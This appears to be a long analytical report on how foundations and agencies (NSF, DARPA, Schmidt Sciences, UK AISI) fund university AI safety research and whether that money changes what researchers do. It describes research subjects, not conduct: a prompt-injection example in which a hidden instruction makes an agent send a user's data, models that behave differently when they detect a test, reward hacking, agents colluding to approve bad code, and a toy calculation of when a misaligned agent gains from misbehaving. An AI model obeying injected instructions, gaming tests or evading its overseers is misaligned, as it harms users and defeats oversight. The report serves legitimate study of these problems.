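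The NSF also excluded several kinds of project, including those that increase safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on ordinary measures such as accuracy. If Professor Haas proposed an image classifier that makes half as many mistakes on a standard set of test pictures, the project would be ineligible, even though a car that used the classifier would probably hit fewer things. Companies and most machine learning labs already try to improve accuracy, so this rule excluded the work that least needed safety funding.

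The NSF also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries. It gave no reason, but security researchers had their own conferences and grants, and attacks on image classifiers were already a popular topic. The rule's drawback was that it also excluded research on jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a chatbot into giving forbidden answers. Two years later, Open Philanthropy listed adversarial machine learning first among its own topics.

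Rules like these can exclude subjects that have other funders, but they can't exclude professors who already work on safety. Haas's existing research on noisy pictures would have qualified, since robustness is the first notion of safety the NSF named. Control engineers were an even better fit. They design the systems that steer aircraft and regulate power stations, and they have long tried to prove that a machine will stay within a set of safe states. The NSF asked for rigorous evidence about a complete system, which favored people who already had the mathematics to provide it. Those people were also the most likely to do the work without a new program.

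The call did allow alignment research. It mentions systems that competently pursue unintended objectives and the need to reverse-engineer what happens inside a trained model. But these topics were optional, and every applicant had to supply a precise definition of safety, which is much easier to write for a drone than for a chatbot.

### About twenty projects, mostly on machines

On October 31, 2023, the NSF announced 11 projects that would share $10.9 million, or about $1 million each.

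| Subject | Universities | Aim of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and vehicles | Princeton | Monitor robots and self-driving cars, and intervene when needed |
| Robots and vehicles | Pennsylvania | Train robots by trial and reward, with safety guarantees |
| Robots and vehicles | Virginia | Test self-driving software on rare situations and fix the failures |
| Robots and vehicles | Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Assess the safety of autonomous systems in uncertain environments |
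| Control methods | Illinois, South Carolina | Let autonomous systems adapt safely to unknown obstacles |
| Control methods | Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Use safety monitoring in operation to improve the design |
| Control methods | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Add safety guarantees to reinforcement learning |
| Power grids | Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Keep learning-based grid systems safe during rare events |
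| General machine learning | Wisconsin–Madison | Detect data unlike what a system was trained on |
| Generative AI | Harvard | Develop checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT, backed by theory |
| Generative AI | UCLA, Illinois | Assess and enforce safety constraints on models that generate sequences |

Eight of the eleven concern robots, vehicles, power grids or control methods, and two concern generative AI. None of the NSF's summaries includes a plan to examine the inside of a model. Timing may explain part of this. The first deadline came six months after ChatGPT's release, so few professors had had time to build a research record on large language models.

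The second round of awards is harder to reconstruct. The best public guide is the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the agenda of a February 2025 meeting of the program's investigators. It lists 21 short talks by them. Eleven match first-round projects, and another was by Claire Tomlin of Berkeley, a partner university in two of those projects. The other nine match no first-round project, and the NSF had planned nine awards for 2024. The program therefore seems to have funded about twenty projects.

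The second-round projects are more varied. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* has an award of $1,499,417, $583 below the maximum, for robots that help older people at home. Other talks covered self-driving cars and groups of interacting agents. Three of the nine sound close to alignment research. Daniel Brown (Utah) spoke on learning what people want, Sandhya Saisubramanian (Oregon State) on aligning an agent's norms with human ones, and Han Zhao (Illinois) on locating and editing information inside a model.

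Adding the two generative AI projects brings the count to about five of twenty. At the average of $1 million each, those five would account for $5 million, the amount Open Philanthropy gave. Open Philanthropy may therefore have got about one dollar of research on its central concern for each dollar it donated, rather than the four that the program's total suggests. This estimate relies on project titles and an average award size, and Brown's award was less than half that average.

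It also assumes that the other fifteen projects do nothing for alignment, which is probably too harsh. The Illinois and South Carolina team, for example, is building on Simplex, an established design in control engineering. A capable but unproven controller runs the machine while a monitor checks its condition. If the machine nears a state from which a simple, well-understood controller could no longer recover it, the monitor switches to that controller. Researchers who want to contain untrustworthy language models have similarly proposed using a weaker but trusted model to monitor a stronger one.

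The comparison fails when researchers try to define the safe region. An aircraft engineer can calculate when a plane will stall, but nobody can list every harmful program an AI agent might produce. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of the February meeting organized by Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania, acknowledges that safety is less well defined for chatbots than for robots. It confirms that most of the program's investigators came from control theory, the study of computers that run physical equipment, or formal methods, which use mathematics to check that a system meets its specification. The organizers invited specialists in machine learning theory and language to broaden the discussion.

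### What the winners had been doing before

Of the projects with a well-documented history, Brown's is the closest to alignment. A robot that learns by watching a person has to infer what the person is trying to do, and a few demonstrations usually fit several goals. Brown's methods assign a probability to each possible goal and then calculate a bound on how badly the robot's behavior could turn out across them. If the robot would do well under goals that together hold, say, 95% of the probability, it can go ahead. Otherwise it needs more demonstrations. *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* (Brown, 2025) proposes to extend these bounds to any kind of human feedback and to design short tests of whether a system's goals match a person's.

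Brown had been working on these problems for years. He finished his doctorate in 2020 at the University of Texas at Austin under Scott Niekum. UT Austin's *Probabilistically Safe and Correct Imitation Learning* describes an algorithm from that period that lets a system reason about risk while it learns to imitate, and in 2021 Brown published a paper on verifying that an AI system's values match a human's. Niekum had held a $470,000 NSF grant from 2016 to 2019 through its Robust Intelligence program. According to the grant's abstract, as reproduced by Grantome, he would design safe learning algorithms with probabilistic guarantees and test them on manufacturing robots.

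So SLES did not change the direction of Brown's research, and he did not need to relabel it. His $439,425 award expanded an existing line of work by about four student-years at the Texas price. Some of that work might have happened anyway, because an ordinary NSF program had funded closely related research seven years before SLES existed.

A joint project between Georgia Tech and Cornell looks more like relabelling. CPS-VO, a website for researchers on computer-controlled physical systems, describes Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech as an expert in reinforcement learning, control theory and safe autonomy, with an NSF early-career award from 2018. His SLES project combines learning methods that use a model of the system with methods that don't, a natural topic given that background. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* reproduces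 the project's abstract. One sentence in the abstract, on why "static coverage provides only limited assurance", is copied from the NSF's call except for one adjective.

This is literally relabelling, but it proves less than it seems to, because applicants often echo a call to show that they have read it, and NSF staff edit the public abstracts. Still, a control theorist with a record in safe autonomy could have changed the opening paragraph and submitted much the same project to another NSF program.

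The Illinois and South Carolina project continued an existing partnership. Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, reports that the South Carolina partner, Xiaofeng Wang, had been a postdoctoral researcher in the lab of the project's leader, Naira Hovakimyan, a professor of mechanical engineering. The third member, Shenlong Wang, is from the Illinois computer science department. If the control lab brought him in because the NSF insisted on machine learning components, then the program steered the lab slightly.

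The NSF had also funded work similar to the power grid project before. *Towards a Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Approach for Safe Operation* presents Dileep Kalathil's research at Texas A&M, which the NSF funded from 2019 to 2022, on making reinforcement learning safe for energy systems. Kalathil was not part of the SLES project, so we can't infer from his grant what its investigators would have done. In *Robustness → Antifragility*, a 2025 progress talk on the SLES project, Ming Jin of Virginia Tech extended the project to cybersecurity. His examples of unforeseen threats included a 2016 cyberattack on a Ukrainian substation. The NSF had ruled out defense against adversaries, so the exclusion seems to have influenced the research less than the proposals.

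Tianyi Zhang's second-round award at Purdue is the one most likely to have steered a researcher toward a new subject. His lab mainly develops tools for programmers and ways to make software more reliable, according to CPS-VO, and the award is for testing and repairing the software of self-driving cars. That may be a change of subject for him, but the work is closer to road safety than to alignment.

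These five projects have the best public records and may not be typical, but they fit the workshop report's description of the investigators. In four of them, the NSF gave more money to people who already worked on safety in their own fields, or to a subject it had funded before. On that evidence, I would expect a large part of the $15 million to have gone to similar research anyway.

### What the projects have reported, and what followed

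The investigators have begun to report results. At the February 2025 meeting, Harvard's Hanlin Zhang spoke on why strong watermarking is impossible. A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies text or images as AI-generated, and a strong one could not be removed without reducing their quality. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* (Xiang, 2025) described progress at Augusta on compressing neural networks and building them from smaller parts, so that verifying them takes less computing.

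The NSF requires grantees to acknowledge the agency and both donors in their papers, although the donation covers only a quarter of the program. A count of papers that acknowledge Open Philanthropy may therefore include some funded mostly by the public.

The NSF has archived the program, and the January 2024 deadline was its last. Several of the awards run into 2027. The agency has continued to fund related research outside the program, including $9 million to Northeastern University for a National Deep Inference Fabric, a platform that lets academics observe the internal computations of large language models. That grant is nearly as large as the first round of SLES, and it supports a kind of research that was not in the plans for any of the first 11 projects.

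Two smaller NSF awards support the same conclusion, and neither depended on a partnership with a safety foundation. NSF's *Controlling Generative Models* describes a Cornell project meant to advance AI safety by making generative models reliable enough for healthcare and education. The University of Arizona reports an early-career award to a professor who is training models to leave out harmful content. But both projects address problems that also affect ordinary users and companies, so they are weak evidence that NSF would fund research on models that deceive their overseers.

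*Science of Safe AI* calls for more public money, arguing that companies give safety a low priority because it is hard to profit from, which leaves the subject to government-funded academics. Many of the workshop participants stood to benefit from such funding. The argument is also too broad, since a company that sells a chatbot has commercial reasons to stop it from making things up or insulting customers. The argument is more persuasive for failures that would harm people other than the customer, or that won't appear until systems are much more capable.

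### AI Forge and the national-security motive

The NSF's next large program in this area is AI Forge, a joint effort with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a research program on interpretability, control and robustness, to be led by DARPA with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models. The agencies held a workshop with eight leading AI companies in January 2026, according to DARPA (2026), and announced AI Forge on June 1.

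DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges, which the agencies will revise every six months. Some aim to help an AI system's operators understand its decisions (interpretability), others seek strong evidence that a model stays within set bounds (control), and the rest concern robustness against deliberate attack, which SLES had excluded. A forum of companies, universities and agencies will choose and fund the projects, which universities will lead. The companies are supposed to contribute computing and access to their models, which few university labs could afford.

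DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could do, according to its *AI Forge* program page. That shows plenty of interest, but responding takes little effort and commits nobody to a project. The agencies had planned to launch the forum in the summer of 2026, but in October DARPA still described it as a future step.

Safety is only part of the motivation for funding AI Forge. DARPA wants systems that work reliably in high-stakes settings and hopes the research will speed up their adoption by industry and federal agencies. In the NSF announcement, Erwin Gianchandani, head of the agency's technology directorate, says he expects the program to "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. A safety foundation might regard faster military adoption as a harm. But one of DARPA's stated aims is to prepare for human control over future, more capable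 systems, a concern Open Philanthropy shares.

Some people in the alignment field welcome the program. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military systems. This is a reasonable hope, because armed forces will use AI whether or not it is safe. But a general may want an interpretability tool to gain enough confidence to deploy a system, while a safety foundation may also want it to find out when nobody should deploy the system. They are most likely to disagree when the tool reveals problems with a system that the military badly wants.

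A funder's motive matters to a foundation deciding what to leave to others, mainly because it affects which research will continue. An army has lasting reasons to want AI that follows orders and resists tampering, so it would probably pay for that research even if nobody feared a catastrophe. The foundation can treat such work as free, but it has less reason to expect military money for problems that don't affect the reliability of deployed systems.

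Even the useful part of AI Forge may partly result from earlier safety funding. Safety researchers had developed much of the work on AI control, some of it with foundation money, before the White House named AI control a priority. To that extent, the new research is induced output.

AI Forge's short grants also limit what it can replace. Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026), a summary of the request to universities, gives a range of $750,000 to $3 million per project for up to one year. At the Texas cost per student, even the smallest grant would pay for more than seven students for a year, but a doctorate takes about five years. A professor can't responsibly recruit seven new students on one year's money, so most of these projects will have to rely on people whom another funder has already trained.

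## Schmidt Sciences: paying established professors to study frontier models

Since February 2025, Schmidt Sciences has funded professors who already have students and equipment, the same kind of professors AI Forge's one-year grants will suit. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy started the philanthropy in 2024. Its safety program pays for research on frontier models, the most capable current AI systems. Many of the recipients had worked on related problems for years, so their earlier work gives some idea of what they would have done without the grants.

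### The case for paying academics

Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* calls academics "underleveraged" in this research, because the leading AI companies do most of the safety work on the largest models. It also argues that companies have less incentive to pursue basic safety science than to improve their products, especially when the benefits are widely shared or far off. The foundation therefore considers advances in this science a global public good that philanthropists should pay for.

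A public good is something people can use whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Suppose a $500,000 study would show how to tell when a model is hiding its reasoning. The result would be worth $200,000 to each of five AI companies and $2 million to everyone else, or $3 million in total. But no company will fund the study alone, because the company would spend $500,000 to gain $200,000, and each would rather wait for a competitor to publish the answer.

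This explains why companies would do too little of the research, but not why universities would. Governments fund university science partly because companies underinvest in public goods, and the NSF alone spends over $700 million a year on AI. The argument is therefore incomplete unless science agencies also neglect safety or professors lack something besides a willing funder. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) makes both claims. Michael Belinsky, who leads the program, says that philanthropy, companies and government all underfund AI safety, and the announcement adds that university researchers lack the resources to contribute effectively.

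The recipients' records fit the claim about resources better than the claim about neglect. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, is using his grant to study why attacks developed for one AI model also work on others. The university's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* notes that his work has long focused on safety and robustness, and that research published in 2023 showed how to get around the guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard. Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois is building benchmarks of how well AI agents can hack, which continues his work in cybersecurity (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*).

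So these professors did not need a foundation to interest them in safety. They might still have been underleveraged if better equipment would have let them do more or work on larger models. In that case a grant would add scale and speed to their work, which are harder to see in a list of publications than a change of subject.

### From small projects to large ones

In its first round, Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million to 27 projects to develop methods for testing and evaluating large language models. The recipients included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. The average grant, about $370,000, would pay for five student-years on the Texas budget, with the foundation's 10% cap on overhead.

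Many of the topics would be normal at any machine learning conference. Two projects study contamination, which happens when a model's training data include questions later used to test it. Another studies scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting how models change as developers add data and computing power. People who train or rank models have their own reasons to study both.

Besides money, the foundation arranged computing from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and access to OpenAI's models through its API, which lets outside programs send prompts and receive replies. Researchers cannot examine a model's internals through the API, and they depend on a company whose products they may be criticizing.

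In March 2025 Schmidt Sciences opened a call for proposals on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Its *AI Safety Science* (2025) offered up to $500,000 for projects of 12 to 18 months. Applicants had 500 words to name the most critical safety challenge or opportunity these models had created and explain how they would address it. The foundation ruled out broad alignment theory and research on catastrophic risk unless the work concerned models' use of computing power to reason before answering.

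Reasoning models were so new that few labs had old projects on them to relabel. However, the foundation judged applicants partly on their track records, and it asked those invited to submit full proposals what infrastructure they had for starting quickly. Like AI Forge's grants, these grants were too short to cover a doctorate, so they mostly had to redirect people already in the lab. They were therefore more likely to change what researchers worked on than to increase the number of researchers.

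The 20 projects in this round are closer to alignment than those in the first. Five of the titles concern whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, legible or worth monitoring. In one of these five projects, Vasilis Syrgkanis of Stanford and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon are trying to improve the trustworthiness of the explanations models give for their answers. Those explanations don't always reflect how the model reached its answer, according to Stanford's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award*. Other projects deal with reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its trainers wanted.

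Some of these awards were well below the maximum. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026), Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington received $300,000 to study whether models, like people, reason toward conclusions they favor. Ohio State University reports that Sachin Kumar received $92,364 for work on safety while a model is answering.

The 2026 call, under the program's new name, Science of Trustworthy AI, was for much larger projects. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to over $5 million in another, for one to three years. Each year, a three-year award of $5 million would equal about 18% of what the median US computing department spends from outside research money, compared with about 1% for Professor Haas's grant.

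The larger tier gives priority to projects that are a primary focus for the professor in charge. This steers research more strongly than paying for a student does, because it takes up the professor's own time. The foundation also published common reasons proposals fail, such as offering a benchmark without a credible argument that it measures what it is supposed to, or not saying what researchers would learn if the project failed. A lab could still relabel old work, but it would have to do more than add a paragraph about risk.

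In the research agenda for the call, Schmidt Sciences asks when a weaker supervisor can check the work of a stronger AI system, and how to detect agents that cooperate to defeat their overseers. It notes that most research on overseeing superhuman systems has been theoretical, but that models are now capable enough for experiments. These questions fit poorly into the NSF's program, which required a precise definition of safety.

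A separate call on interpretability, due in May 2026, offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and steer deceptive behavior in language models. It would suit Haas's study of whether models conceal what they know, so she could apply to the same foundation twice. In June, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced another call, worth up to $10 million, on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. Its partners are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google.org and ARIA, a British research agency. Awards run up to $300,000 or $1 million, depending on the tier, according to University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*. Google DeepMind's participation slightly weakens the claim that companies won't pay for public goods, although a shared call is also a standard way to keep funders from waiting for each other to pay.

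Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions on its main 2026 call, Trustworthy AI, by the summer. In mid-November, the news on its homepage included 28 new fellows in AI2050, its fellowship program for AI researchers, but no awards from that call. The evidence on what the funding produces therefore comes from the two smaller rounds.

### Agent reliability at Princeton

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has a grant to make AI agents more reliable by designing verifiers, which check whether a system's output is accurate (Schmidt Sciences, *Arvind Narayanan*). This subject is close to ordinary machine learning. His group has since published a study of how reliable agents are.

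In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize most benchmarks for reporting only how often an agent succeeds. Two agents that each complete 60% of their tasks get the same score, even if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails at random. Only the first agent's failures are predictable enough for a user to plan around them.

To measure the difference, the researchers run each task several times and calculate the share of successes, *p*. They score the task's consistency as (2*p* − 1)² and average the scores over all tasks. With five runs, an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Other metrics cover how well an agent handles faults and reworded instructions, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. The researchers leave safety violations out of the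 overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

They tested 15 models on two benchmarks. *New Paper*, the group's blog post about an earlier set of 14 models, describes one benchmark as a set of general assistant tasks and the other as simulated customer service. Reliability had improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy had risen much faster.

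This is useful to anyone who worries about AI agents in important jobs, but the motive need not be alignment. The researchers exclude value alignment and deliberate attacks from their study. They also cite a survey of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Companies that sell agents therefore have a strong reason to make them reliable. They have less reason to publish comparisons in which their product does badly, so independent measurement is still partly a public good.

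Narayanan directs a center for technology policy and has spent his career scrutinizing technology independently, so his group would probably have studied reliability without a safety funder. It might have tested fewer models, though, because repeating every task on 15 of them is expensive. The group's acknowledgments mention credits from OpenAI and Google as well as grants.

### Prompt injection in Zurich

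Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich works on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize a report and email the summary to a colleague. If the report contains a hidden instruction to send the user's data to a stranger, the agent may obey, because it receives the user's instructions and the report as one stream of text.

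Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* presents a defense called CaMeL, developed by Tramèr and his collaborators, as one of the program's results. CaMeL uses two language models. One plans the steps from the user's request alone. The other reads the untrusted documents but cannot take actions, so it can't carry out instructions hidden in them. The foundation says CaMeL resisted all or nearly all known attacks and could still do most of its intended tasks.

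It is hard to credit the grant with much of this, because Schmidt Sciences announced its awards in February 2025 and the team published CaMeL in March. Even if the money arrived some months before the announcement, the idea was probably well advanced by then. Tramèr says only that the support helped to refine and accelerate the project. He also says that questions from the foundation's staff during the application helped him think about the problem, which suggests that even an unsuccessful application might have done some good.

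Tramèr also had other ways to pay for this research. Schmidt Sciences' *Florian Tramèr* lists research awards from Google and Amazon, a doctorate on the security and privacy of machine learning, and a company he co-founded, Invariant Labs. Companies need defenses against prompt injection because customers won't trust an assistant that leaks their email. When OpenAI released its Atlas browser in 2025, researchers tricked it with prompt injection within hours. Tramèr's lab would almost certainly have done this kind of research without Schmidt Sciences, so the grant may matter more for the general programming framework he promised to develop next.

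For a funder worried about misaligned AI, CaMeL is also only a partial substitute for alignment research. It protects an aligned agent from outsiders, but separating the planning model from untrusted documents helps much less if that model has bad goals of its own.

### Models that know they are being tested

Thilo Hagendorff's research at the University of Stuttgart is much harder to explain without a concern about misalignment. He studies evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. If models behave well only when they recognize a test, a good result is weak evidence of how they will behave in use. One of the 20 projects on reasoning models, probably his, is called "Investigating Hawthorne Effects in Large Reasoning Models", after the idea that people change their behavior when they know someone is studying them.

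Reasoning models make the question easier to study because their written reasoning sometimes mentions that a request looks like a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarizes two methods used by Hagendorff, Knecht and Florin. They compared a model's behavior when its reasoning mentioned a test with its behavior when it didn't. They also wrote part of the reasoning themselves, let the model continue, and checked whether its answer changed. In the openly available models they studied, stated awareness of being tested had little effect on benchmark results.

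Other researchers have found larger effects. Aranguri and Bloom reported that such awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests, and Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being evaluated. The results may differ because the studies tested different models and behavior. Models trained on documents about how safety tests work also score as safer without ever mentioning a test, so a model's written reasoning may miss some of the effect, and Hagendorff's methods can't correct for this.

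Researchers would probably have studied the question without this grant. In May 2025, while Schmidt Sciences was still inviting full proposals, researchers who had done part of their work at Microsoft published *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*. They found patterns of internal activity linked to test awareness, then strengthened or weakened them to see how the models' behavior changed. The effects on safety were significant, but their size and direction varied between models. Schmidt Sciences cites the paper in its 2026 agenda.

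Of the three projects, Hagendorff's is the most likely to have shrunk or disappeared without safety-motivated funding. He was clearly interested in the subject, since his University of Stuttgart profile lists experiments on deception and on models that resist being shut down. The profile also names Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences as his group's funders. If Schmidt Sciences had turned him down, Coefficient Giving might have paid for the project. Without either of them, he would have needed support from a science agency, which might have funded experiments on whether chatbots behave differently when watched.

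### Several funders behind one lab

Hagendorff's funding also shows how hard it is to credit a single foundation. The University of Stuttgart announced both grants together in *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety* (2026). It said they would support research on deceptive agents and evaluation awareness, but did not link either topic to a particular funder.

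The Princeton study has the same problem. Its acknowledgments name Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Princeton's own funds. Schmidt Sciences had announced a project on verifiers, and Open Philanthropy a benchmark of AI research and development. A general study of reliability is related to both but is not quite what either funder announced.

Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences often fund the same professors. Of the eight university grants in Open Philanthropy's benchmark call, four went to projects led by professors who are also listed under Science of Trustworthy AI in Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees*: Narayanan, Karthik Narasimhan, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Graham Neubig. A fifth went to a project led by Percy Liang, who is an AI2050 fellow. Narasimhan's projects are also close in topic. Open Philanthropy funded his software-engineering benchmark, and Schmidt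 Sciences' *Karthik Narasimhan* describes a project to create tests of how reliable and consistent software-engineering agents are.

Both foundations look for capable people with relevant experience, so they often choose the same ones. Schmidt Sciences also adds to this overlap by introducing its researchers to other AI safety funders at its annual gathering. The introductions may crowd in funding by bringing new money to the field, but if the other funders would have spent the same amount on someone else, the introductions only concentrate the money in fewer labs.

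Suppose Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving would each pay for all of Haas's $500,000 project, but they agree to split the cost. If either withdrew, the other would pay the full amount. Each foundation's additionality is therefore zero, even though the project would not exist if both withdrew. Now suppose instead that neither can give more than $250,000 and the project can't be done for half the money. Each can truthfully say that the whole project depended on its grant, and anyone who adds up their claims will count the project twice.

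Crediting each foundation with half a project gives the correct total in both cases, but it is a poor guide to either foundation's decisions. When Coefficient Giving considers a renewal, it should ask what would happen if it alone stopped funding the project, and how much of its money would be free for other work. To judge whether universities would do alignment research anyway, one has to consider what would happen if all the safety funders withdrew at once.

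Even then, some money might remain. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of AI agents and one of the first 27 projects, acknowledges support from both Schmidt Sciences and two DARPA contracts. DARPA has military reasons to want dependable agents, so it might have paid for more of the work if Schmidt Sciences had not.

Pooled funds make the money even harder to trace. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Schmidt Sciences as a backer of that fund alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Schmidt Sciences also contributes to the Alignment Project, which the UK's AISI leads. Neither the donors to pools like these nor the professors who receive the grants can say whose money paid for the work.

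## The UK AI Security Institute and other national institutes as funders of universities

The Alignment Project, one of the funds that Schmidt Sciences pays into, awarded £27 million (about $36 million) to some 60 research projects in its first round. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK government's science and technology department, runs the fund. AISI is better known for testing new AI models than for funding academics. It designed the fund partly to recruit economists, physicists and other experts who had never worked on alignment.

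### From testing models to paying universities

Testing can reveal that a model deceives its users without showing developers how to build one that doesn't. So the AI Security Institute (AISI) also develops ways to reduce the risks from advanced AI with outside researchers. In July 2025, the UK government announced the Alignment Project in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which argues that today's methods of controlling AI will probably not be enough for more capable systems. In the announcement, Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, calls alignment urgent and under-resourced.

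AISI's first grants, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, covered a broader subject than alignment. They pay for research on what happens when hospitals, courts, banks and transport systems rely on AI. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 300 applicants competed for 20 awards of up to £200,000. Two existing British research funders led the review, and AISI made the final choice.

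About five of the 20 projects are close to alignment. In one of them, Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang at Oxford are studying hard choices, in which neither option is better but the two aren't equal either, so a small improvement to one doesn't necessarily make it the better option. An AI system that gives every option a single score can't represent such a choice. Chang developed this idea long before the grant, so AISI probably paid to extend it to machines. Most of the other projects cover subjects such as disinformation, workers' skills and AI in the courts.

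In March 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its Challenge Fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on problems such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. On its *Grants* page, AISI asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This makes additionality a condition of the grant, but AISI can hardly enforce it, because every applicant has good reason to say they would drop the project without the money. Reviewers can at most reject projects that applicants have visibly started.

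The Alignment Project followed four months later, with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. Transformer called it a meaningful addition to the field's funding. The fund later grew to £27 million, still less than a quarter of the $157 million that Coefficient Giving reported for technical safety in 2025.

### How an application became a grant

Haas could have applied to the Alignment Project from the United States, since the fund accepts researchers from any country. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed six weeks for sending an expression of interest. It set limits of 500 words for the problem and approach, 500 for the deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget.

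AISI's own researchers then judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce usable results, and whether the team could deliver it. The timetable allowed one week for this. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, they shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

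Each shortlisted applicant spent the next three or four weeks revising the proposal with a Research Sponsor, who was an AISI researcher. They worked on the plan, the budget and the theory of change (the argument for how the research would reduce risk). The sponsor had no vote on the result. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors stay off the final panel because they might favor proposals they had helped write. That panel made recommendations to a selection board, and AISI announced the 60 winners in February 2026.

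A sponsor can make relabelling easier or harder. If Haas wanted to pass off her old work on noisy pictures as alignment research, an expert sponsor could help her write a far better paragraph about risk than she could alone. But the same sponsor would probably ask what anyone can learn from noisy pictures about a model that resists oversight, and might persuade her to run a different experiment. The sponsor also stays involved after the award, typically through monthly calls, and AISI pays the university monthly in arrears, after the university reports on its milestones. Haas would therefore find it hard to return to her old subject before the grant ends.

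However, AISI recommends projects of six months to two years and will not pay for a whole four-year doctorate. Like AI Forge's grants and Schmidt Sciences' early ones, its grants can redirect people already in a lab to alignment research, but other funders have to pay for their training.

### The universities' share

Universities lead at least eight of the 60 projects. Stanford has three, the universities of Toronto and Alberta have two each, and economists at Yale and MIT share one. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two of the Stanford projects. Ben Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and John Duchi leads a study of what data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

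At least eight Alignment Project awards involved universities, and the true number is probably much higher. Universities took part in 17 of the 20 systemic safety grants, and the same proportion would mean 51 Alignment Project awards. However, the Alignment Project may have attracted more competition from specialized safety organizations. Its awards included one to LawZero, a nonprofit that is designing an AI system with as little agency as possible, and one to the ELLIS Institute, a research institute in Tübingen, Germany.

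The average award of £450,000 (about $600,000) is somewhat larger than Haas's hypothetical grant. If universities won between 50% and 85% of the awards, and those awards were of average size, they received between £13.5 million and £23 million.

### Two projects by newcomers

AISI chose its topics to attract people from other fields. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* concentrates on areas that AISI thinks the AI safety community underrates. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* arranges the questions by academic discipline, so an economist can go directly to the economics questions. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) told a forum for users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that the fund's core aims included getting more theorists to work on safety. He wanted people who had never worked on it before, and invited forum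 members to a conference in London.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who work on mechanism design and information design. Mechanism design means choosing rules so that people with private information and their own aims produce the result the designer wants. For example, in a sealed-bid auction for a painting where the winner pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by bidding less than the painting is worth to them, so the bids reveal what people would pay. Information design means changing what people know while keeping the rules fixed.

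One part of their project models how an AI system's behavior adapts to its users' preferences over time, and the trade-offs that result. The other part studies memory, because developers can make an AI system forget things, which employers can't do with people. For example, if two AI agents review each other's code and remember their past dealings, they can trade favors by approving bad code. Wiping a reviewer's memory after each review prevents this, but the reviewer also forgets which mistakes the other agent tends to make. The economists want a systematic way to decide how much capability a developer should give up for safety.

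Information design might help with models that recognize tests. Suppose a misaligned agent gains 1 unit if it misbehaves in real use, but loses 9 if it misbehaves in a test, because its developers will retrain it. If it thinks the probability of a test is *q*, it gains on average from misbehaving only when 1 − *q* is greater than 9*q*, or when *q* is below 10%. The developers can therefore deter it without disguising every test, as long as more than a tenth of the situations that look real to the agent are tests. This assumes that the agent weighs gains and losses like a player in an economic model, which may be a poor description of a language model.

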